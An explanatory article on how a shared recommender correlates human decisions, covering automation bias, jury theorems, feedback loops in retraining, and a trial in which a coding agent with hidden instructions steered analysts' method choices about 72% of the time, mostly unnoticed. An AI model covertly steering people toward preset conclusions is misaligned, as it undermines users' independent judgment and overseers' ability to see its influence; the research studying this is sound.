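# Correlated human decisions under one algorithmic recommender

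## What it means for many decisions to share one recommender

Hospitals, public offices and firms often give their staff a computer system that recommends a decision, but leave the final decision to a person. When many people consult the same system, their decisions can shift together, and an error in the system can make many of them wrong at once. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation, although much of it comes from that system.

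Suppose an office employs nine reviewers to decide disability benefit claims, each with the authority to grant or refuse a claim. Before any of them decides, the same program analyzes the file and displays a recommendation to grant or refuse. All nine separately review a difficult claim, and all nine refuse it. Their agreement carries a lot of weight if each reviewer worked through the medical evidence. But if most of them read the recommendation and found no reason to object, the nine refusals represent something closer to one opinion.

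The program in this office is a *recommender*, a system that proposes a decision, score, ranking or analysis that a person may accept or reject. It need not involve machine learning. It could be a checklist on a cockpit display or a chatbot that summarises a case file and suggests what to do. Each reviewer is a *decision-maker*, the person who formally decides after seeing the recommendation. The *follow rate* is the probability that a decision-maker adopts the recommendation instead of reaching a separate judgment.

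### Automation bias

Following a good recommender is often sensible, but people can do it too readily. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to miss what it did not flag, without adequate checking. The term comes from cockpit research of the 1990s. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in computational pathology, credits the concept to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues described how people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

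The bias takes two forms. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka defined a commission error as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In the benefit office, a reviewer commits the first error by refusing a sound claim because the screen reads "refuse", and the second by overlooking a forged medical certificate because the program raised no flag. Omission errors are harder to spot afterwards because the file contains no bad advice.

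An early study of the problem used a simulated engine failure. In *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), twelve airline crews flew a NASA simulator with a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge every item by hand, and the other sensed completed items automatically. Just after one take-off, a fire warning flashed and went out, and both engines lost power, the right one far more than the left. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) examined the crews' responses. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of those who had it complied, while 25% of those with the traditional checklist made the same mistake.

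Those percentages are less firm than they sound. Each of the three checklists was used by only four crews, so the comparison is three crews against one, which is too few for a precise effect size. The mechanism that Mosier, Palmer and Degani proposed is more useful than the numbers. They suggested that a checklist that displays the state of the aircraft encourages crews to read the checklist instead of the aircraft, so they gather less information themselves. The result also bears directly on shared recommenders, because three crews with the automatic checklist made the same wrong choice in separate sessions, without copying each other.

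Skitka's first experiment tested the two forms of error on a larger scale. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong directive on six more. Students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. They still missed about 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without the aid. They also followed about 65% of the wrong directives, even though their gauges contradicted them.

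The aid still helped overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, against 84 for the others. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would reasonably have bought it. Skitka also noticed that the aided students, who had taken on its mistakes along with its strengths, performed almost exactly at the aid's own reliability of 88%.

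Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which professional pilots did no better than students had in the laboratory. The pilots received a false engine-fire message after a briefing that had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

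Researchers disagree about why people do this. Mosier and Skitka's explanation is that people use the aid as a short cut to save effort. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both automation bias and the related habit of complacent monitoring to overtrust in the system. Skitka's data don't fit a simple version of overtrust well, because her students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at around 81% when it was really 94%, and still followed it into error. But the students who most believed that the aid improved their accuracy also made more errors of both kinds, so some form of trust played a part. Jovchevski and colleagues keep both explanations by separating a weak bias, in which the person never consults the contradicting evidence, from a strong one, in which the person sees the evidence and defers to the machine anyway.

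Jovchevski and colleagues also require contradicting evidence to be present for an error to count as automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction may be biased if the instruments show the discrepancy, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. Similarly, if the benefit office's program misjudges a claim and nothing in the file reveals the mistake, nine reviewers can all follow the program and be wrong without being inattentive. Automation bias makes shared errors more frequent and harder to excuse, but reasonable reliance on a common source is enough to produce them.

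According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Some people err the other way and reject advice that is better than their own judgment, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes one established measure of the bias, which is to count the cases in which a person first had the right answer and then gave it up for the system's wrong one. This measure captures only commission errors, and it requires a *blind judgment*, which the person records before seeing the recommendation or anyone else's decision.

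### Correlated decisions and correlated errors

Two good reviewers agree most of the time because both are right, so there is nothing wrong with their decisions being correlated. An institution should worry about *correlated errors*, which fall on the same cases, or in the same direction, more often than they would if the reviewers judged separately.

To tell the two apart, hold the true answer fixed. Judgments are *independent* in the sense that matters here if, once the true answer is fixed, they carry no further information about each other. Write D₁ and D₂ for the decisions of two reviewers and T for the true answer, and read the upright bar as "given":

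P(D₁, D₂ | T) = P(D₁ | T) × P(D₂ | T)

Suppose two reviewers decide the same claim, and the right answer is "grant". If we don't know the right answer, learning that the first reviewer granted the claim makes it more likely that the second will too, since both are responding to the merits. Once we know the right answer, the first reviewer's decision no longer helps predict the second's, so an error by the first makes an error by the second no more likely.

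High agreement between reviewers does not prove that their decisions are dependent. Suppose two independent reviewers are each right on 80% of claims, whether the right answer is "grant" or "refuse". Both are right on 64% of claims and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If each were right 95% of the time, they would agree on more than 90%. A better test of dependence is how often both are wrong. If the 80% reviewers were both wrong on 10% of claims, instead of the 4% expected from independent reviewers, something would be linking their mistakes.

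Reviewers can make correlated errors even without a shared recommender. A misleading medical report will mislead most people who read it, and colleagues who trained together share blind spots, so real reviewers are seldom exactly independent. The fair comparison for a group that shares a recommender is therefore with the same group working without it, rather than with perfect independence.

### The same case, or many cases with a common feature

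The benefit office could use its nine reviewers in two ways. The first is to put several of them on the same claim, as a panel, as a second opinion, or as a chain of officials who sign off in turn. An institution pays for the extra people to guard against one person's mistake. But if the recommender is wrong about the claim, everyone who follows it is wrong too, and the extra reviewers who do so don't protect the claimant from the error.

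Skitka tested the smallest version of this arrangement. Forty-eight students performed the flying task alone with the aid, and another 96 worked in pairs that shared one aid, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students working alone. The shared aid may not fully explain this result, because the experiment included no unaided pairs. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, and only the first could press the buttons. Still, the experiment shows that adding a second person who uses the same aid may do little to reduce errors.

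More commonly, each reviewer handles a separate set of claims. Their errors can still be correlated if many of the claims share a feature that the recommender misreads. For example, if the program treats a few weeks of seasonal farm work as proof that a claimant can hold a steady job, each of the nine reviewers wrongly refuses some seasonal workers. No disagreement arises because the reviewers don't see one another's claims, and each sees too few such refusals to notice a pattern.

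Reviewers who share a recommender make correlated errors when the program's mistakes follow a feature that the files have in common. If the mistakes fell on files at random, one reviewer's wrong refusal would not help predict the next one's. Because they follow a shared feature, a recommender that is very accurate on average can still be wrong about nearly everyone in a small group with that feature.

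*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a case in which many decisions relied on one system, though the system was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Faulty accounts at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. One dishonest manager could explain a shortfall at a single branch, but explaining all the cases this way required hundreds of thieves, which was much less plausible than a fault in the system that had produced all the figures.

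Several employers can also use the same recommender. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many organisations rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones.

### Other ways for people to end up agreeing

Suppose the reviewers decided one after another and each could see the earlier decisions. After two refusals, the third reviewer might think her colleagues had probably spotted something, and refuse even though her own reading of the file favored approval. The fourth would then see three refusals. This effect, called an information cascade, depends on the order of the decisions, and the office can stop it by hiding earlier decisions from later reviewers. Hiding them would not remove the influence of a shared recommender, because it advises each reviewer directly.

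Group pressure also works differently from a shared recommendation. A reviewer under group pressure thinks the claim is good but votes against it to avoid standing alone, so a secret ballot would reveal her dissent. It wouldn't change the vote of a reviewer who has accepted the program's recommendation to refuse the claim, because she now believes the refusal is right. In practice the mechanisms mix. In a chain of sign-offs, for example, the first official may follow the program and the others may follow the first official.

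A shared rulebook also makes people decide alike, by design. If the law bars claims filed after a deadline, the office wants nine identical refusals of a late claim, and nobody would treat them as nine separate findings that the deadline is fair. A bad rule can spread error as widely as a bad recommender, but people can read a rule, argue about it and repeal it, and everyone knows that the decisions share it as a source. Managers may well want a recommender for the same consistency, which is legitimate as long as they don't count the resulting signed decisions as separate opinions.

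Full automation is the extreme case, where the program refuses the claim and no person decides anything. Its errors are as correlated as possible, but no person appears to have confirmed them. An office with a follow rate of 100% would produce the same decisions as the program alone, but each would have a reviewer's name on it.

### A running example

In a simple example, every claim has a right answer, grant or refuse. A reviewer working unaided is right with probability 0.8, and the recommender is right with probability 0.9. On each claim, a reviewer adopts the recommendation with probability 0.7, the follow rate, and otherwise decides as they would unaided.

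The numbers depend on three simplifying assumptions: reviewers follow bad recommendations as often as good ones, each reviewer decides separately whether to follow, and, given the right answer, their unaided judgments are independent of one another's and of the recommender's. Real reviewers may reject an absurd recommendation but accept a plausible one, and they may also struggle with the files that the program gets wrong. The figure of 0.7 is illustrative, though it is not far from the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students obeyed.

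Under these assumptions, an aided reviewer is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87. Each reviewer is more accurate with the recommender than without it, so an office that audited its reviewers one at a time would find no problem.

The same audit could easily overestimate how much the staff rely on the program if it counted every match with a recommendation as a case of following it. A reviewer who never looked at the screen would still match the recommendation on 74% of claims (72% where both were right and 2% where both were wrong). Reviewers in this office follow the recommendation on 70% of claims, but their match rate is about 92% because they also match it on 74% of the claims they decide on their own.

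## How a shared recommendation makes separate decisions err together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, treats many people privately consulting one AI source as a new form of social influence. In the benefit office, the strength of this influence depends on the follow rate *a*, the recommender's error rate *e*, and the error rate *u* of a reviewer working unaided. In the running example, *a* = 0.7, *e* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.2.

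### Two reviewers and one program

Take a claim that the program gets wrong. A reviewer who follows the program is certain to be wrong, and a reviewer who judges alone is wrong one time in five:

P(reviewer wrong | program wrong) = a + (1 − a)u = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

On a claim that the program gets right, a reviewer can go wrong only by judging alone:

P(reviewer wrong | program right) = (1 − a)u = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

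Each reviewer is wrong 6% of the time when the program is right and 76% of the time when it is wrong. Because the program is wrong on one claim in ten, a reviewer's average error rate is 13%, the same as before and lower than the 20% rate without the program. But all nine reviewers get the same recommendations, so the claims with the 76% error rate are the same for all of them.

The covariance of two reviewers' errors is the probability that both are wrong, minus what that probability would be if their errors were independent. In this model the errors *are* independent once we know whether the program is right, so all of the covariance comes from the shared swing. The swing equals the follow rate (0.76 − 0.06 = 0.70), whatever the value of *u*, and its variance gives the covariance:

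Cov = a²e(1 − e) = 0.49 × 0.09 = 0.0441

The covariance includes the factor a² because two reviewers copy the same mistake only when both follow the program. Halving the follow rate therefore cuts the covariance to a quarter. The variance of one reviewer's errors is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.1131. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives an error correlation ρ of about 0.39, where 0 means uncorrelated and 1 means identical.

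With the program, two reviewers are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.76² + 0.9 × 0.06² = 6.1% of claims, up from 4% without it, even though each reviewer errs less often than before.

### The majority of nine

Suppose the office sends a claim to all nine reviewers and goes with the majority. The panel fails when five or more are wrong. For unaided reviewers, the binomial formula puts the chance of that at 1.96%. With the program, the same calculation has to be done twice, once with an error rate of 0.76 and once with 0.06, and the results weighted by how often the program is wrong or right:

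P(majority wrong) = 0.1 × 0.958 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.096

So the program cuts each reviewer's error rate from 20% to 13% but raises the panel's from 2.0% to 9.6%. If nine reviewers were each wrong 13% of the time independently, the majority would be wrong on 0.3% of claims. The results for other follow rates are below.

| Follow rate | One reviewer wrong | Majority wrong when the program is right | Majority wrong when the program is wrong | Majority wrong overall |
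|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.4% | 35.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 13% | under 0.1% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

A little reliance on the program helps slightly. Per 1,000 claims, a follow rate of 0.1 prevents about 6.4 wrong decisions among the 900 claims the program gets right and adds about 5.7 among the other 100. It adds so few because the rest of the panel usually outvotes the reviewers who follow a bad recommendation. More reliance can't prevent many more errors, because the unaided panel was wrong on only 2% of claims. At a follow rate of 0.7, reliance prevents about 18 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims but adds about 94. For a panel of nine, the two effects cancel at a follow rate of about 0.12.

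The program helps smaller panels more. Three unaided reviewers reach a wrong majority on 10.4% of claims, and the program lowers that to 9.5%. With five reviewers, it raises the rate from 5.8% to 9.2%. An office that uses the program at a follow rate of 0.7 therefore gains almost nothing by enlarging a panel beyond three, and going from five reviewers to nine makes its decisions slightly worse.

### Condorcet's theorem and the opinion leader

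The usual argument for asking more people rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their votes are independent, then the majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right as the group grows, and that probability approaches certainty. Similarly, if a coin is biased toward heads, heads will almost certainly outnumber tails over enough tosses. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) notes that thirteen such voters, each right 80% of the time, have a majority that is right more than 99% of the time.

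Secret voting does not secure the independence that the theorem needs. Common causes such as a shared witness are enough to correlate votes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

The follow-rate model is old in this literature, where the recommender is called an "opinion leader". Grofman and his co-authors credit a version to unpublished work by Guillermo Owen in 1980, in which each voter sides with the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. In their example, leader and voters are each right 60% of the time, and a follow rate of only 0.2 is enough to make a large group exactly as reliable as its leader.

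Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, generalized the model to voters of differing ability and to more than two options, and gave the follow rate below which large groups still reach the correct answer. In the benefit office, when the program is wrong, a large panel gets the claim right only if fewer than half of its members are expected to err, so *a* + (1 − *a*)*u* must be below 0.5. With *u* = 0.2, the follow rate must be below 0.375. Above that threshold, a very large panel is right exactly when the program is right, on 90% of claims, and adding reviewers does not help. Below it, accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows, but slowly. At a follow rate of 0.3, a panel of 101 is still wrong on about 1.1% of claims.

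The threshold does not depend on the recommender's accuracy, so a better program can make the panel err more often if reviewers follow it more. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues similarly that Condorcet's theorem can fail because a leader's opinions are reliable, so good leaders may be bad for a democracy's collective judgment. Suppose an upgrade raises the accuracy of the office's program from 90% to 95%, and the follow rate rises from 0.3 to 0.7 as a result. Each reviewer's error rate falls from 17% to 9.5%, but the panel's rises from 3.9% to 4.8%.

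Whether the reviewers count as independent depends on what one holds fixed. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, warned that having an opinion leader does not easily rule independence in or out. In this model, the reviewers are independent once we hold fixed both the right answer and the recommendation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this seldom rescues Condorcet's theorem, because voters would then have to be right more than half the time under *every* setting of the common causes, including the misleading ones. Given a bad recommendation, the office's reviewers are right only 24% of the time. The encyclopedia's more realistic version of the theorem allows voters to be misled on some cases, and concludes that a huge group is only about as good as the facts its members share.

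### How many judgments the nine are worth

Averages have the same problem as votes. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes Francis Galton's 1907 report on a fair where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The typical guess was much further off, but high and low guesses canceled out. If a trusted butcher had told everyone in the queue a weight 100 pounds too high, the error that came from the butcher would not have canceled out, however many people guessed.

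The effective number of judgments puts a figure on this loss. If *n* judgments each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of *m* independent judgments has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the nine reviewers, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As *n* grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, here about 2.6. Five reviewers are already equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones, so the last four add only about 0.2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, concluded more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

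Researchers who use panels of AI models as judges have measured such correlations directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's accuracy was 72.0% and the best single model's was 71.8%, while independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. These models had no common adviser, so the match with the benefit office is a coincidence, but the formula applies whatever the source of the correlation. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labeling, 21 judge configurations had an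 average correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel with few effective votes can still be useful.

However, the effective number describes an average, and it can be misleading for a majority vote. Suppose all nine reviewers follow the program on busy days, which are seven in ten, and ignore it on quiet days. The follow rate is still 0.7, and each reviewer is still wrong on 13% of claims. The error correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.58, and the effective number falls to 1.6. Yet the majority is now wrong on only 7.6% of claims, down from 9.6%, because the nine reviewers judge independently on quiet days.

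Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains that individual accuracies and pairwise correlations do not determine the probability of every pattern of votes, so panels that match on those measures can differ in how often their majorities are right. He proves one theorem in which positive correlation always lowers the accuracy of a competent jury, and another, for a different family of voting patterns, in which correlation has no effect. By Kaniovski's account, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the conclusions of Condorcet's theorem still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a limit, which is lower for larger juries. Sven Berg modeled voters who are influenced by the votes before theirs, so an early mistake can persist through later votes. An institution that wants to know how its panels will perform therefore needs to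 know how the dependence arises as well as how strong it is.

### A thousand claims of one kind

The same arithmetic applies to whole categories of claim when each reviewer has a separate pile. Suppose the claims come in many equally common kinds, such as those from seasonal farm workers or people with a particular back injury. If the program is right about every claim in nine kinds out of ten and wrong about every claim in the tenth, it is still right 90% of the time. But for 1,000 claims of a single kind, spread over any number of reviewers, its recommendations are either all right or all wrong.

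Without the program, about 200 of the 1,000 decisions on each kind of case are wrong. Because the reviewers err independently, that total rarely falls outside 175 to 225. With the program, about 60 are wrong if it reads that kind correctly, and about 760 if it doesn't. Over ten kinds, one of which the program misreads, total errors fall from 2,000 to 1,300, but errors on the misread kind almost quadruple.

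If the program's mistakes instead fell at random on individual files, each kind of file would have about 130 wrong decisions, and the program's accuracy, the follow rate and each reviewer's error rate would stay the same.

Hiring more reviewers doesn't help claimants whose claims the program gets wrong. A thousand decisions on one kind of claim have an effective number of about 2.6, so their error rate varies about as much as that of two or three independent decisions. In the unaided office, a wrongly refused claimant who applies again has an 80% chance of a correct decision from the next reviewer. In the aided office, a claimant whose kind of claim the program gets wrong has a 24% chance with every reviewer.

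### Errors that people already share

The jump from 2.0% to 9.6% uses a baseline of nine reviewers who err independently, which real people seldom do. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined three large collections of human judgments made without a shared recommender. Three people labeling the same small photograph were all wrong 39 times as often as independent people of the same accuracy would be. The figure was 2.7 both for judging the emotion in a video clip and for forecasting world events. Three aided reviewers in the benefit office are all wrong about 20 times as often as they would be if they erred independently. Photographs that confuse everyone can therefore correlate people's errors more strongly than this office's program does.

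Such clustering can determine whether the program helps or harms a panel. Suppose one claim in five is hard, and reviewers err on 40% of hard claims and 15% of easy ones, which still averages 20%. An unaided majority of nine is then wrong on 5.8% of claims. If reviewers instead err on 60% of hard claims and 10% of easy ones, the majority is wrong on 14.7%. Adding a program that is equally likely to err on hard and easy claims raises the first panel's error rate to 9.6% and lowers the second's to 9.7%. The second panel improves because its reviewers were already erring on the same claims, and the program errs on different ones. Even if all the program's mistakes fell on hard claims, the second panel's error rate would still fall, to 10.1%.

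Some evidence suggests that people and machines fail on different cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which human decisions correlated more with other humans' decisions than with a machine's. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment of *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), AI help during the task raised individual accuracy and lowered a measure of shared errors from 47.1 to 25.7. The simple model predicts more shared errors, but the drop fits the case where a recommender reduces errors that people already shared. Majorities still did worse than majorities of equally accurate, independent diagnosticians would have.

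A recommender can therefore reduce shared error when its users already make the same mistakes. The risk that it increases shared error is greatest for a group whose members have different training, information and habits, because their errors are the most independent to begin with. The forecasting data hint that seeing each other's judgments may matter more than having the same training. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, but members of one team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. The teams may not have been formed at random, so something else about them could explain the difference.

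### Reviewers who have seen the screen

The model also assumes that a reviewer who doesn't follow the program judges as if she hadn't seen its recommendation. In practice she may have seen "refuse" on the screen before she opened the file and read the medical evidence in that light, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If anchoring raises her error rate when she judges for herself from 20% to 40% on claims where the program is wrong, and lowers it to 15% where the program is right, the error correlation at a follow rate of 0.7 rises from 0.39 to 0.50. The panel's error rate only rises from 9.6% to 9.9%, because it was already close to the program's own 10%. The effect is larger in an office that thinks it relies on the program lightly. At a follow rate of 0.3, anchoring raises the panel's error rate from 3.9% to 7.0%.

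The AI's influence might continue after people stop using it. Some participants in *Tool and Trainer?* had AI help only during training and then diagnosed alone. Their individual accuracy was 71.0%, against 67.8% for those who never had AI, and their majority's accuracy was 73.3%, against 70.5%. But their majority's shortfall from what independent diagnosticians would have achieved was slightly larger, at 6.4 percentage points against 5.1. Their shared-error score, however, was slightly lower, so the two measures give conflicting results.

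Selective distrust helps the office. A reviewer may accept routine recommendations and look harder at one that seems odd. If reviewers follow 40% of bad recommendations and 73% of good ones, the overall follow rate is still 0.7, but each reviewer is wrong on only 10% of claims and the majority on 5.5%. That is much better than 9.6%, but still worse than the 2% for nine people with no program. To match that 2%, reviewers would have to follow no more than about one bad recommendation in five. Skitka's students followed about 65% of wrong directives, although measured follow rates vary a good deal between settings. Distrust also helps only when the file gives reviewers a reason to doubt the recommendation.

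### When the program learns from the decisions it shaped

Many offices would update the program, and the obvious training data is the decisions their own reviewers have signed. Of 1,000 claims of the unlucky kind that deserved a grant, the reviewers refused about 760 and granted about 240. A new version that learns the most common decision for each kind of claim will therefore learn to refuse these. If the office had trained it on decisions made without the program, about 800 of the 1,000 would have been grants, and it would have learned to grant them.

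An error survives this kind of retraining if most decisions on the misread kind repeat it, that is, if a + (1 − a)u exceeds one half. The same condition decides whether a large panel can overcome a bad recommendation, so the threshold is again a follow rate of 0.375. Below that rate, the reviewers' own judgment outweighs the program's mistake and the next version corrects it. The mistake returns in every version if the follow rate is above the threshold, and collecting more decisions only makes the pattern clearer. On kinds that the program read correctly, 94% of the decisions are right, so the new version still handles them well and the managers see no deterioration.

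Testing the program against the same decisions will not expose the problem either. By that measure, the program appears to be right 92% of the time, slightly better than its true 90%. On the kind of case it always gets wrong, it scores 76%. A manager might conclude that these cases are only somewhat difficult and that reviewers and the program usually agree on them.

The outcome depends on how the new version learns. If it refuses each kind of claim as often as the reviewers did, including 76% of the unlucky claims, its error rate on those claims falls to 59% after the second round and eventually approaches 20%. But its error rate on the other nine kinds rises from zero to 6%, then 10%, and also ends near 20%, leaving the program only as accurate as an unaided reviewer.

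Evidence from outside the feedback loop can break it. A successful appeal shows that a refusal was wrong, and the next version of the recommender can learn from that if the office records the appeal result in place of the original decision. But appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, since people whose claims the office wrongly grants have no reason to complain. They also depend on claimants who know they have been wronged and can afford to appeal.

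New staff can learn from the old files too. A trainee who studies past decisions on seasonal workers finds three refusals for every grant, and may conclude that the office reads the rules that way. If trainees come to refuse such claims 76% of the time when judging alone, a follow rate of 0.7 produces about 930 wrong refusals in 1,000. If the office then switched the program off, they would still wrongly refuse about 760.

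## How closely people follow recommendations

The program makes the benefit office's panel of nine more accurate only if reviewers follow it on fewer than about one claim in eight. A very large panel can overcome a bad recommendation only if the follow rate is below 0.375. It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether real people follow recommendations that rarely, because someone who matches a recommendation might have decided the same way alone. An experimenter can solve this problem by choosing the recommendation at random. If people then match it more often than chance, the recommendation itself must be the cause.

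### A trial with randomly chosen advice

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported such a trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, to analyze data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Anthropic makes the agent and published the research.

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized a voluntary advisory service for its members. Its board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or end it, and wanted to see a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4%. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a definition and settle three other questions of method. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the two defensible answers to each question. An article in the Chinese technology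 outlet 新智元, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the share of analysts who chose the answer their agent favored.

| Question | The two answers | Chose the agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | By the change after enrollment, or by current levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
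| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Each answer could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, which was enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each question, a virtual coin flip decided which answer the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that answer as its own view, to raise it when the analysis reached the relevant point, and to make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide inconvenient results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. No analyst guessed that the agent's views came from the experimenters.

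Over the four questions, the analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time. This overstates the follow rate, since an analyst who ignored the agent would still match its coin-flip answer half the time. Suppose an analyst follows the agent with probability *a*, and otherwise chooses as she would alone, picking option A with probability *p*. She then chooses A with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*p* if the agent favors A, and (1 − *a*)*p* if it favors B. The difference between these probabilities is the follow rate *a*, whatever *p* is.

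Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated this difference at 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. In the benefit office's terms, the analysts' follow rate was about 0.72, almost the same as the 0.7 in the running example. The lower end of the interval, 0.60, is still well above 0.375.

### Analysts with and without a view of their own

Much of this influence didn't require the agent to change anyone's mind. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference on 77% of the decisions before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

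In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. These analysts changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference the researchers put at 53 points. Thirty-eight cases are too few to give a precise rate, but the effect is too large to attribute to chance. One of these analysts spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two of the plan's decisions, and the analyst accepted.

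A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favored, but the agent had less direct influence on this decision. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favored extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favored ending it. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), though a trial with 50 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

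By then the agent had already shaped the estimate behind the recommendation. Once an analyst had calculated a gain of, say, 6% against a threshold of 3 to 4%, they had little left to decide. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who left the final decision to a person but let the agent guide the earlier steps would therefore still have given the agent much of the influence over the outcome.

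### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices without looking back at the conversation. In their answers, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15% figure doesn't prove that the other analysts were unaware of the influence. An analyst asked why she chose a statistical method may give the reason without saying where she heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager who read their explanations would find little sign of the agent. Confidence ratings would not have helped the manager detect its influence either, because analysts who took the agent's side on all four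 questions rated their confidence at 71 out of 100, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once.

The analysts also had good reason to use the agent. Of the 50 who used it, 3 made serious errors of method or coding, compared with 6 of another 11 who chose to work without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. The groups were not random, so the comparison may partly reflect who chose to work without AI, but it shows why an employer would be reluctant to take the agent away.

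### Why one agent's habits matter

In the trial, each analyst's agent had its own coin flips, so two analysts who deferred to agents with opposite preferences would have disagreed with each other. In ordinary use there is no coin flip, and everyone gets whatever the agent favors by default.

That default can be very stable. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no preference. Suppose many analysts use an agent that always favors the same answers to the four questions of method, and they follow it as often as the analysts in the trial did. If each analyst's choices on the four questions are independent of one another, about 55% of the analysts will choose exactly the agent's combination. If they chose at random among the sixteen possible combinations, about 6% would.

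Both answers to each question were defensible, so these analysts would not be making correlated errors in the strict sense. But a board that received ten matching reports could easily conclude that the result didn't depend on the method, when the analysts had all used much the same one. A reviewer who checked the reports for mistakes would find nothing wrong with the choices. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) relays the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus.

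The 91% comes from one agent working on one task, and other setups give more varied results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts test the same hypothesis on the same dataset, but varied the underlying model and the wording of the prompt. The analysts differed in their methods much as teams of human researchers do. People who use different models, or describe the task differently, may therefore get different advice.

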